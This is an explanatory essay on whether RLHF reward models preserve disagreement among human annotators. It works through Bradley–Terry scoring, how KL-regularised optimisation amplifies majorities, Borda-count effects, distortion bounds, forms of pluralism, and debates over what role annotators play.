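# Do RLHF reward models preserve the diversity of human judgements?

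## How a reward model turns many people's judgements into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write rules for, such as tact or clarity. People compare responses, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a single numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

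RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check an answer about abortion or road pricing, so developers rely on people's preferences, and people disagree. There is real dispute about what happens to that disagreement when a reward model turns those preferences into a single score.

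### From comparisons to a trained model

The basic idea goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared two short clips of a software agent's behaviour and said which was better. Most later accounts follow the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's team started with a language model that had already learned to imitate answers written by hired labelers, and three steps followed.

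First, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Second, the team fitted the reward model. They took a language model and replaced its final layer, which turns its internal state into words, with one that outputs a single number. Third, they used that number as the reward for training the language model that writes the responses. In this step the language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

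To get from choices to numbers, the second step needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) is the score of response A. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way, to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, a gap of 1.39 gives it 80%, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%.

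Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves, because adding the same amount to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 3.2 can therefore be judged good or bad only by comparing it with another score.

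Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. In practice the developers minimise a loss:

loss = −(average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)))

A pair's loss is about 0.1 if the current scores gave the actual winner a 90% chance, and 2.3 if they gave it a 10% chance. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all pairs. Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. Pushing the two scores far apart would reduce the loss on the 60 pairs that A won but greatly increase it on the 40 that A lost. The average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, because the formula then gives A a 60% chance of winning.

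The third step has an objective of its own:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy is π, y is a response it generates, and π₀ is the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and it is zero when the two are identical. Developers choose β, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and without it the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

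This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in an appendix:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The new probability of each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e raised to the power of the score divided by β, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Dividing by a β in that range makes every gap between two scores 10 to 100 times larger.

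### Where the annotator disappears

Each training example for a reward model contains the prompt, the winning response and the losing one, but not who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model as an input. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. So the company trains its chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money. Everyone answered honestly, but the data did not include family income, which would have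 explained their answers.

Once the raters' identities are dropped, their disagreement can show up only in the size of the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60–40 split, whatever its cause. The raters may all have been close to indifferent, they may have formed two camps that were each quite certain, or they may have been tired and clicked carelessly. How much each cause contributes to disagreement is an open question. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and add that researchers think much of it is random noise.

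Real data often doesn't even record how people's judgements split. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money the team had only one contractor label most comparisons. A pair with one label looks unanimous, so the reward model can learn about disagreement only indirectly, from similar pairs on which different people happened to choose differently. Whether the gaps between its scores are the right size then depends on how well it generalises. According to the same paper, the labelers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI's team doubted that their average preference was always the right target. The team suggested that, for text that bears heavily on a minority group, one might give more weight to labelers from that group.

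### Three things that "preserving diversity" can mean

Suppose a city is considering whether to close its centre to cars. Response A argues for the closure and response B argues against it. Half of the annotators live in the centre, and 90% of them prefer A. The other half drive in from the suburbs, and 30% of them prefer A. The pooled preference, the share of all annotators who prefer A, is 60%. A well-fitted reward model therefore scores A above B by 0.41.

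The reward model's scores preserve only part of the diversity of these judgements. Putting the gap of 0.41 back into the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the overall 60%, but not the 90% and 30% for the two groups, because two groups at 60% each would have led to the same gap.

Agreement disparity instead measures how unevenly the reward model agrees with different groups. The model ranks A first, as do 90% of the residents but only 30% of the commuters, so the disparity is 60 percentage points. With more than two groups, it is the largest gap between any two.

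One could also look at the range of judgements that the trained policy expresses. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy argues for the closure 98% of the time.

These three properties can vary independently of one another, as a few changes to the example make plain.

| Prefer A (centre / suburbs) | Score gap | β | Pooled preference implied by the scores | Agreement disparity | How often the policy writes A |
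|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 60% | 60 points | 98% |
| 90% / 30% | 0.41 | 1 | 60% | 60 points | 60% |
| 60% / 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 60% | 0 points | 98% |
| 60% / 60% | 5 | 1 | 99% | 0 points | 99% |

Raising β to 1 restores the 60–40 split in the policy's output, but the reward model still agrees with the commuters as rarely as before. If the two groups have the same views, the disparity between them disappears, but a small β narrows the output just as much. In the last row, a badly fitted reward model exaggerates the gap between the scores. It still ranks A first, so a test of agreement would not detect the error, even though the scores imply near-unanimity when 40% of people disagree. Evidence about one column is therefore only weak evidence about the others, and treating it as stronger causes a good deal of confusion.

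The first and third rows also contain the same amount of disagreement overall, 60 against 40, but it is distributed differently. Between-group variance is how far the average judgements of different groups lie from the overall average. It is large in the first row, where the groups average 90% and 30% against an overall 60%, and zero in the third. Within-group variance is how far members of the same group differ from one another. It accounts for all the disagreement in the third row and some of it in the first, where the commuters split 70–30. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that variation within groups can be substantial and that a demographic label does not identify a single group opinion. A standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is judging, so its scores do not represent the differences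 between groups.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

There are several conflicting ways for a policy to express a range of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and so treats human variation as noise, when it could be a signal. The paper defines three alternatives.

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If asked repeatedly about the car-free centre, it would argue for the closure 60% of the time and against it 40%. This suits a researcher who uses the model to simulate a survey. It serves a single user less well, because that user sees only one answer from the distribution and has no way of knowing this. Sorensen and colleagues also note that a faithful copy of a population's opinions includes the harmful ones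 in proportion, and that it is unclear whose opinions a general-purpose chatbot should copy.

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under this approach, the model presents all the reasonable answers, possibly in one response. It would give the arguments for closing the centre, for allowing exemptions and for leaving things alone. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they decide carelessly, the model gives a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one.

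Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully represents a stated perspective or group when asked to. If a user wants to understand the commuters' objections, the model should give the objections that commuters actually have. Its answers can become caricatures, especially if the perspective is as broad as a nationality or a religion.

A model can succeed at one of these while failing another. Suppose annotators prefer a response C, which lays out both sides of the question, to A or B. The reward model scores C highest, and the policy writes it nearly every time. The output hardly varies, but each response gives the reader the full range of views. Sorensen and colleagues allow that RLHF may encourage Overton pluralism in this way, to the extent that people prefer such responses, so low variety in a model's output doesn't prove that it presents a narrow range of views. High overall fidelity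 doesn't prove that a model represents each group accurately, either. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The average is 50% for both the people and the model, so they match perfectly overall even though the model misrepresents both groups.

### What the two main datasets record

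Measuring any of this requires human judgements that come with information about the people who made them. Most preference data lacks this information. The two datasets that include it and are used most often in this debate record quite different things.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. They wrote their own opening prompts, some on any subject they liked, some on a matter they considered important and some on a matter that divides their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The United States and British samples roughly match the census. Preferences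 varied widely. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when compared with three others picked at random.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the data lifelike but hard to analyse. If two groups give different ratings, they may simply have asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found that background predicts topic to some degree; older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. They also found that preferences still differed within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked, but these clusters are small. Participants may also have used the rating slider differently, so that a 70 from one person means the same as a 50 from another. All of them were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they were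 disproportionately White, Western and educated.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy, with the distribution of answers in the American public as a whole and in 60 demographic groups, but no model responses. Everyone in a poll answers the same questions, so the comparison between groups is far cleaner than in PRISM. However, the polls cover one country, in English, and choosing among four options differs from the open-ended conversations people have with language models. Santurkar and colleagues offer their measures as a probe and warn developers against optimising for them blindly, since matching American opinion exactly may not be desirable.

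Survey data can still be used to examine a reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every possible answer to each survey question as if it were a response, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with those of each group. The comparison assumes that people would reward the response that states their own opinion. They might often do so, but a commuter who opposes the closure could well rate a response that weighs both sides above one that simply agrees, and OpinionQA contains no data on that choice.

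## The view that a single reward score erases minority judgements

Several groups of researchers think the loss of minority judgements follows from how RLHF works. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that people from different backgrounds want different things from a language model, but developers fit the reward model as though one person had made all the choices. On their account, the reward model learns an average in which each group counts according to its share of the annotators. The policy is then trained to please that average person, so a small group with unusual preferences barely affects the result. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, also argue that a single reward model inadvertently favours dominant groups. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the average person a "mythical user" and ask whether a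 policy trained for this user serves real people well even on average.

This argument combines losses of information that occur at different stages. The comparisons may fail to capture something about people's views, the reward model may be unable to represent what the comparisons do capture, or the optimiser may remove something that the scores still contain. The distinction matters in practice because a better reward model can't repair damage that the optimiser does.

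### How the optimiser turns a majority into near-unanimity

The simplest case has two responses, A and B, and a share p of annotators who prefer A. A well-fitted reward model gives A a probability of p, which fixes the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Applying the exact solution of the training objective to both responses and dividing A's probability by B's gives:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

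If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the first factor on the right is 1, and the policy writes A with probability:

π(A) = p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

Slocum and colleagues prove this result for two responses, and it explains the 98% in the car-free example. A 60–40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. With β = 1 the odds stay the same, but with β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1, or 98%.

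| Share who prefer A | Policy writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The reward model's scores still preserve the 60–40 split, but optimising against them removes the minority preference from the output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no KL penalty, even a 51–49 split would produce a policy that always writes A.

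Raising β to 1 restores the split only if the starting model is equally likely to write either response. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the starting model writes A 90% of the time. With β = 1, the policy writes A 93% of the time. If the starting model writes A only 1% of the time, the policy writes it 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse": if the starting model gives one of two responses all the probability, the trained policy does the same, however people voted. They present this as a danger to minority opinions, but under their formula the views that disappear are those the starting model rarely expressed, which may be majority views.

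A small β exaggerates the majority, while a large one keeps the policy close to the starting model. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance doesn't remove the bias. Slocum and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One encourages varied output and the other discourages text that is improbable under the starting model, and a single β sets the strength of both. Both papers propose training objectives that treat variety separately.

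These results describe the exact optimum, assuming that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Real training often stops early. Xiao and colleagues accept that this would reduce the bias, though it wouldn't eliminate it.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence that collapse occurs in practice is also less direct than it appears. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and compared the probabilities that the starting model, Llama-2-7B, assigned to them. The preference implied by these probabilities was very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text becomes less probable with every word added. But for the same reason, two essays that both argue for a car-free city centre can differ enormously in probability. Comparisons of single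 texts don't measure the total probability of all the essays on each side, which is what matters to readers.

Training may also narrow the output before it reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a policy that learns by maximising its average reward. The more often the policy already produces an outcome, the more strongly training reinforces it, so the more common of two equally good outcomes increases its lead. This happens only when some other outcome is worse, because if all rewards are equal, no outcome beats the average and the probabilities don't change. On a grid with four equally good targets, a standard algorithm ended up going to one of them most of the time. The paper's tasks, such as grids and molecule design, involve no human opinions, so the results support the mechanism but don't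 show how much it affects judgements.

### What the score cannot record

The reward score itself also loses information, so fixing the optimiser would not be enough. For example, everyone in one population might pick A over B 60% of the time, while in another, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. A reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 between the scores for A and B from both populations, so any policy trained on those scores will treat the two populations identically.

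Counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, one can calculate how the disagreement is distributed. In the first population every group averages 0.6, however one draws the groups, so the between-group variance is 0. In the second, take the two camps as the groups. Their averages are 1 and 0, and the overall average is 0.6:

between-group variance = 0.6 · (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 · (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

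The residents and commuters who disagreed about the car-free centre fall between these extremes.

| Population | Score gap | Between-group variance | Within-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone torn 60–40 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% always A, 40% always B | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 30% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The two variances add up to 0.24 in every row. For a choice between two options, the total is always p(1 − p), so the pooled preference determines it. A reward model that correctly predicts the pooled preference therefore preserves the total disagreement, but not how much of it is between groups and how much is within them. Real demographic groups rarely divide by opinion as neatly as the two camps do, so actual values will usually be closer to the third row than to the second.

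The missing information isn't hard to collect by asking each person the same question twice. People in the second population would give the same answer both times, while those in the first would do so only 52% of the time, assuming each answer is independent of the last. Gölz and colleagues similarly observe that a method could use the pattern across several choices by the same person. Standard reward modelling doesn't use this pattern.

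### How much a small group loses

When two groups' preferences are averaged, the pooled preference differs from each group's by the other group's share of the annotators multiplied by the difference between the groups. In the car-free example, the groups differ by 60 points, so with equal shares the pooled figure of 60% is 30 points from each. If residents make up only a tenth of the annotators, the pooled figure falls to 36%, which is 54 points from the residents' preference and 6 from the commuters', and the reward model now ranks B first.

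Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and they compare the weights learned from everyone (φ) with those that fit group u alone (φᵤ):

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η) / (4D)

The group's share of the annotators is η, and D limits how large the features can be. The term ε measures how distinctive the group is, meaning how much further its preferences are from some comparison group's than any other group's are. The result applies only if ε is positive. The paper's main theorem extends the result to the policy. A policy trained on everyone's choices must score lower on the group's own reward than one trained for that group alone, and the guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups that are small or distinctive.

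Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result rules out less than its name suggests. When two groups want incompatible things, no single policy can be best for both, however many reward models the developers fit. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning a separate reward for each group doesn't determine what one shared policy should do. Their bound also applies to the majority, since 1 − η is above zero for any group smaller than the whole population. The theorem therefore shows that shared models involve compromise, and that the compromise tends to disadvantage small groups more.

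Their experiments used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different preferences. They trained single reward models on different mixtures of the two groups and measured how often each model predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers from both groups, the model was right 67% of the time for one and 70% for the other, so a single score could serve both tolerably well. Accuracy for the second group fell to 49% when the first was twice as large, and only a further seven points, to 42%, when the first was ten times as large. That was worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group was 72%.

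The trained policies showed the same pattern. On three datasets with ten-to-one mixtures, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. It chose the trained model's answers 54–56% of the time for the larger group, but only 45–46% for the smaller one. By this measure, training left the minority slightly worse off. The comparison used only 50 prompts, though, and Chakraborty and colleagues had built the groups to disagree. The experiments show what a single score does to a minority whose preferences conflict with everyone else's, but they don't measure how often real groups differ so sharply.

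Part of what looks like erasure by averaging is a shortage of data from small groups, which a separate score for each group doesn't solve. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a group's own reward model depends on how many of its members' choices are in the data. They repeated an experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, using that paper's own remedy, which trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. The minority still had to supply roughly 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's.

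### With three responses, the majority can lose

So far the single score has favoured the majority whenever the starting model had no leaning, but this can fail when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. It covers only the reward model, not the optimiser.

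Suppose the responses about the city centre are A, which argues for closing it to cars, B, which argues for closing it with exemptions, and C, which argues for leaving it alone. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's count is 70%. C's count is 20%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B.

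A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known defects of the Borda count that RLHF inherits. Whether it is a defect in this example is debatable, because B is everybody's first or second choice, while 40% of people like A least. But the result contradicts the claim that a single score simply lets the majority win, because the minority's first choice has won.

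The example also limits the earlier finding that scores preserve the pooled preference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices puts B's score 0.31 above A's, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. One number per response can't reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores only approximate them. If the starting model writes all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the policy writes B about 95% of the time, so the optimiser amplifies the reward model's error. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to more than two responses by assuming that some set of scores fits everyone's choices, which rules out cases like this one.

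Which response wins can depend on which comparisons the developers collect. If annotators rarely saw C, comparisons between A and B would dominate the data and A would score highest. An election's candidates are fixed before anyone votes, but a language model can write an endless variety of responses, and its output changes as developers collect more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this objection to earlier work by Dai and Fleisig. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes it harder to say which election a real reward model corresponds to.

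Annotators can manipulate a Borda count as well. If the 60% who favour A pretended to like C better than B, B's count would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a weakness of RLHF whenever annotators have a stake in the outcome.

### When the minority cares more

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but little about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college admissions chatbot depends on this missing information. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour the response that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

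Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that a standard reward model does rank responses by average benefit if the hidden differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. That might describe careless or tired raters, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where the differences between students concern one particular piece of information. Giving strong feelings less weight isn't always a mistake, either. They warn that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

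Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how a standard reward model weights people. They assume that each person values a response as a weighted sum of its features, and that the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences, with more weight on people whose choices are less predictable. Someone who would choose either response half the time has a weight of 0.25 on that comparison, while someone who would choose the same response 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01.

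In their simplest example, 70% of people mildly prefer an option to the alternative, by 1 unit, and 30% strongly dislike it. The first group chooses it 73% of the time, which gives it 51% of all choices even if the second group never chooses it, so the reward model ranks it first. If the dislike amounts to 10 units, the option makes people worse off by 2.3 units on average, and a stronger dislike would increase the harm without changing the ranking.

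Aouad and colleagues' formula doesn't quite support their conclusion that in the limit a reward model ignores the people who care most. As a person's preferences grow stronger, the person's weight shrinks at about the same rate, so their influence levels off instead of falling to zero. The reward model therefore gives each person at most one full vote, much as an ordinary election does. In the example, those who hate the option still vote against it, and it would lose if they made up 40% of the population.

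They also tested standard reward modelling on simulated people with preferences matched to those of real users. Its rankings disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons. This bias is noticeable but much smaller than the worst cases in the theory.

### The most that could go wrong

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad those worst cases can get by a training method's "distortion", which is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit the method's policy does achieve, in the least favourable population. A distortion of 2 means that people could get, on average, half of the benefit that was possible. In their model, benefits run from 0 to 1, and each person prefers response x to response y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's benefit and s measures how reliably people choose what is better for them.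 (Gölz and colleagues call s β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) When s is 5, a person picks the best possible response over a worthless one 99% of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5 and close to s/2 for larger values. For example, let s be 5 and suppose a fifth of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost exactly cancel, so A wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other response. A's average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but this difference doesn't appear in the comparison data, so the minority's judgement is lost before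 anyone fits a reward model.

Fitting a single reward score can add to the loss. If the policy isn't kept close to its starting model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is then at least about s for large values of s and at most the square of the expression above. They compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the rates at which responses beat one another without reducing them to scores. The distortion of Nash learning equals the unavoidable minimum.

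With a limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. Most people love c and mildly like a, while a tiny minority loves b. Annotators nearly always compare a and b with c and hardly ever with each other, so the reward model fits the common comparisons better than the rare one and scores b above a. This does no harm as long as the policy can produce c. But if the starting model almost never produces c and the limit prevents training from changing that, training shifts the policy towards b instead of a. In this case, the reward model's error harms nearly everyone outside the minority because the limit keeps c out of reach.

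This failure depends on annotators comparing responses that the starting model seldom writes. Developers commonly draw the responses from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be in that case. Their bounds describe the least favourable population, so they don't predict how much distortion an ordinary population would experience.

### What the critics would put in its place

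The researchers who object to a single score don't agree on what a policy should do instead. Suppose 60% of people want A, 40% want B, and everyone gains 1 unit from getting what they want. For Slocum and colleagues, proportional representation would mean writing A 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes average benefit, the standard used by Gölz and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, would write A every time, for an average of 0.6 units against 0.52 under the proportional policy. The objective in *MaxMin-RLHF* is to maximize the benefit to the worst-off group, which here means writing each response half the time. So a method with no distortion could still never give 40% of people the response they want, and results about average benefit are not evidence that the output should mirror the population.

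All three policies also give every user the same mixture of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) separates the loss this causes from the loss caused by learning from comparisons. In its example, half of the users want one response and half want the other. Any shared policy achieves an average benefit of 1/2, even if the developers know exactly what everyone wants, whereas a policy that can distinguish the two types of user achieves 1. Improving the reward model therefore can't close the gap while everyone receives the same mixture. Knowing a user's group helps only if it reveals something about what the user wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it reveals nothing, the worst case is as bad as it is without group labels.

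## The view that a reward model should score quality, not reproduce disagreement

Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller may act on the one answer they read. If 80% of annotators preferred the correct answer to a wrong one, a policy with distributional pluralism would give one user in five the wrong dose. A policy that always wrote the higher-scoring answer would give it to nobody, so users here need the narrowing that critics of RLHF object to. Agreement disparity can also be harmless on such questions, because a good reward model should agree less with a group that believes a medical myth more often than another group does.

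The argument extends to matters of opinion. A reader who is undecided about the car-free city centre gains little from an essay chosen at random, for or against, in proportion to public support. She needs a good account of the question, and knowing how many people are on each side is little help in writing one. On this view, a reward model should measure how good a response is, and most disagreement between annotators is measurement error.

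Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, supports this for questions with a right answer. If many people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. For example, take 50 annotators who are each right 60% of the time and who split 30 to 20 in favour of A. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that A is correct are:

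(0.6³⁰ · 0.4²⁰) / (0.4³⁰ · 0.6²⁰) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

That is a probability of 98%, the same as the optimiser produced from a 60–40 split with β = 0.1. The match depends on the number of annotators, but it shows that amplifying a majority can be reasonable. When the majority merely has a different opinion, 98% is an exaggeration.

The theorem fails if people's errors aren't independent. Fifty people who have all read the same false claim provide little more evidence than one, and the optimiser amplifies their shared mistake just as readily. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer for the annotators to find, which is doubtful for many of the questions developers ask them.

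### What the annotators are there to do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say why annotators' judgements should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons. Under the "extension" model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under the "evidence" model, they know something the designers don't, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Under the "authority" model, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, whether or not they are correct. With Coyne's own examples of suitable questions, the implications for disagreement are roughly these:

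| Role of annotators | Suitable question | Meaning of a 60–40 split | Must the scores keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Some annotators misjudged what the designers want | No |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Some annotators are wrong | Usually not |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | The community is divided | Yes |
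| Authority over the outcome | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | One side has won a vote | Depends on what is fair |

Coyne classes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against labeler applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under extension, Coyne argues, complaints that the annotators are unrepresentative are misplaced, because the annotators are supposed to judge as the designers would. But a developer who works this way can't also present the result as the public's judgement. Coyne calls doing so "misattribution" and warns that it can seem to shift responsibility for harm away from the developer, who made the decisions.

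For questions of fact, a simple majority label may be enough, but it still matters who the annotators are. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know. Sometimes only members of a group can foresee how a response would harm them. If 3 annotators in 100 recognise an insult that the other 97 miss, the 3 are right, but averaging gives their judgement little influence. This is a serious problem for the defence of averaging, even if quality is all that matters. It is a reason to give some annotators more weight, which is different from reproducing everyone's views in proportion.

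When annotators provide evidence about a community, the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. Coyne therefore recommends recording the percentage on each side instead of a single verdict. A well-fitted reward model already preserves that percentage for the population as a whole, but not for each group. The policy can use the percentage without varying its answers, since one response can tell the user that most people find a word offensive and many do not. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so.

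Under the authority model, the scores don't always have to preserve disagreement either. Majority rule is the usual way to settle a dispute, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can win on another. A demographic group that loses on every issue has less reason to accept the result, and Coyne allows that such cases may call for giving minorities more weight. In Coyne's account, annotators also have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgements. The 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT met neither condition.

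Coyne recommends collecting and combining judgements separately for each quality a developer cares about, so that factual accuracy and offensiveness, for instance, follow different rules. Someone must still decide how to weigh the qualities against each other in one reward, and that could be the designers, experts or the public. The defence of averaging is strong for dosage and tone but weak for offensiveness, and a reward model trained on preferences that don't separate these qualities treats them all alike.

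### Several views in a single answer

Similar answers can still serve people with different views if each answer sets out several of them, as the response that gave both sides of the car-free debate did. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for this effect in Llama 2, which is now an old model. They compared the 7-billion-parameter version, trained only to continue text, with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. They drew five responses from each model to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice.

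On the yes-or-no questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means they used the same set of words. On the open-ended questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.34. So the output became less varied, but the responses also became about eleven times longer on the yes-or-no questions and nearly four times longer on the open-ended ones. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 respectively, up from 2.2 and 3.1.

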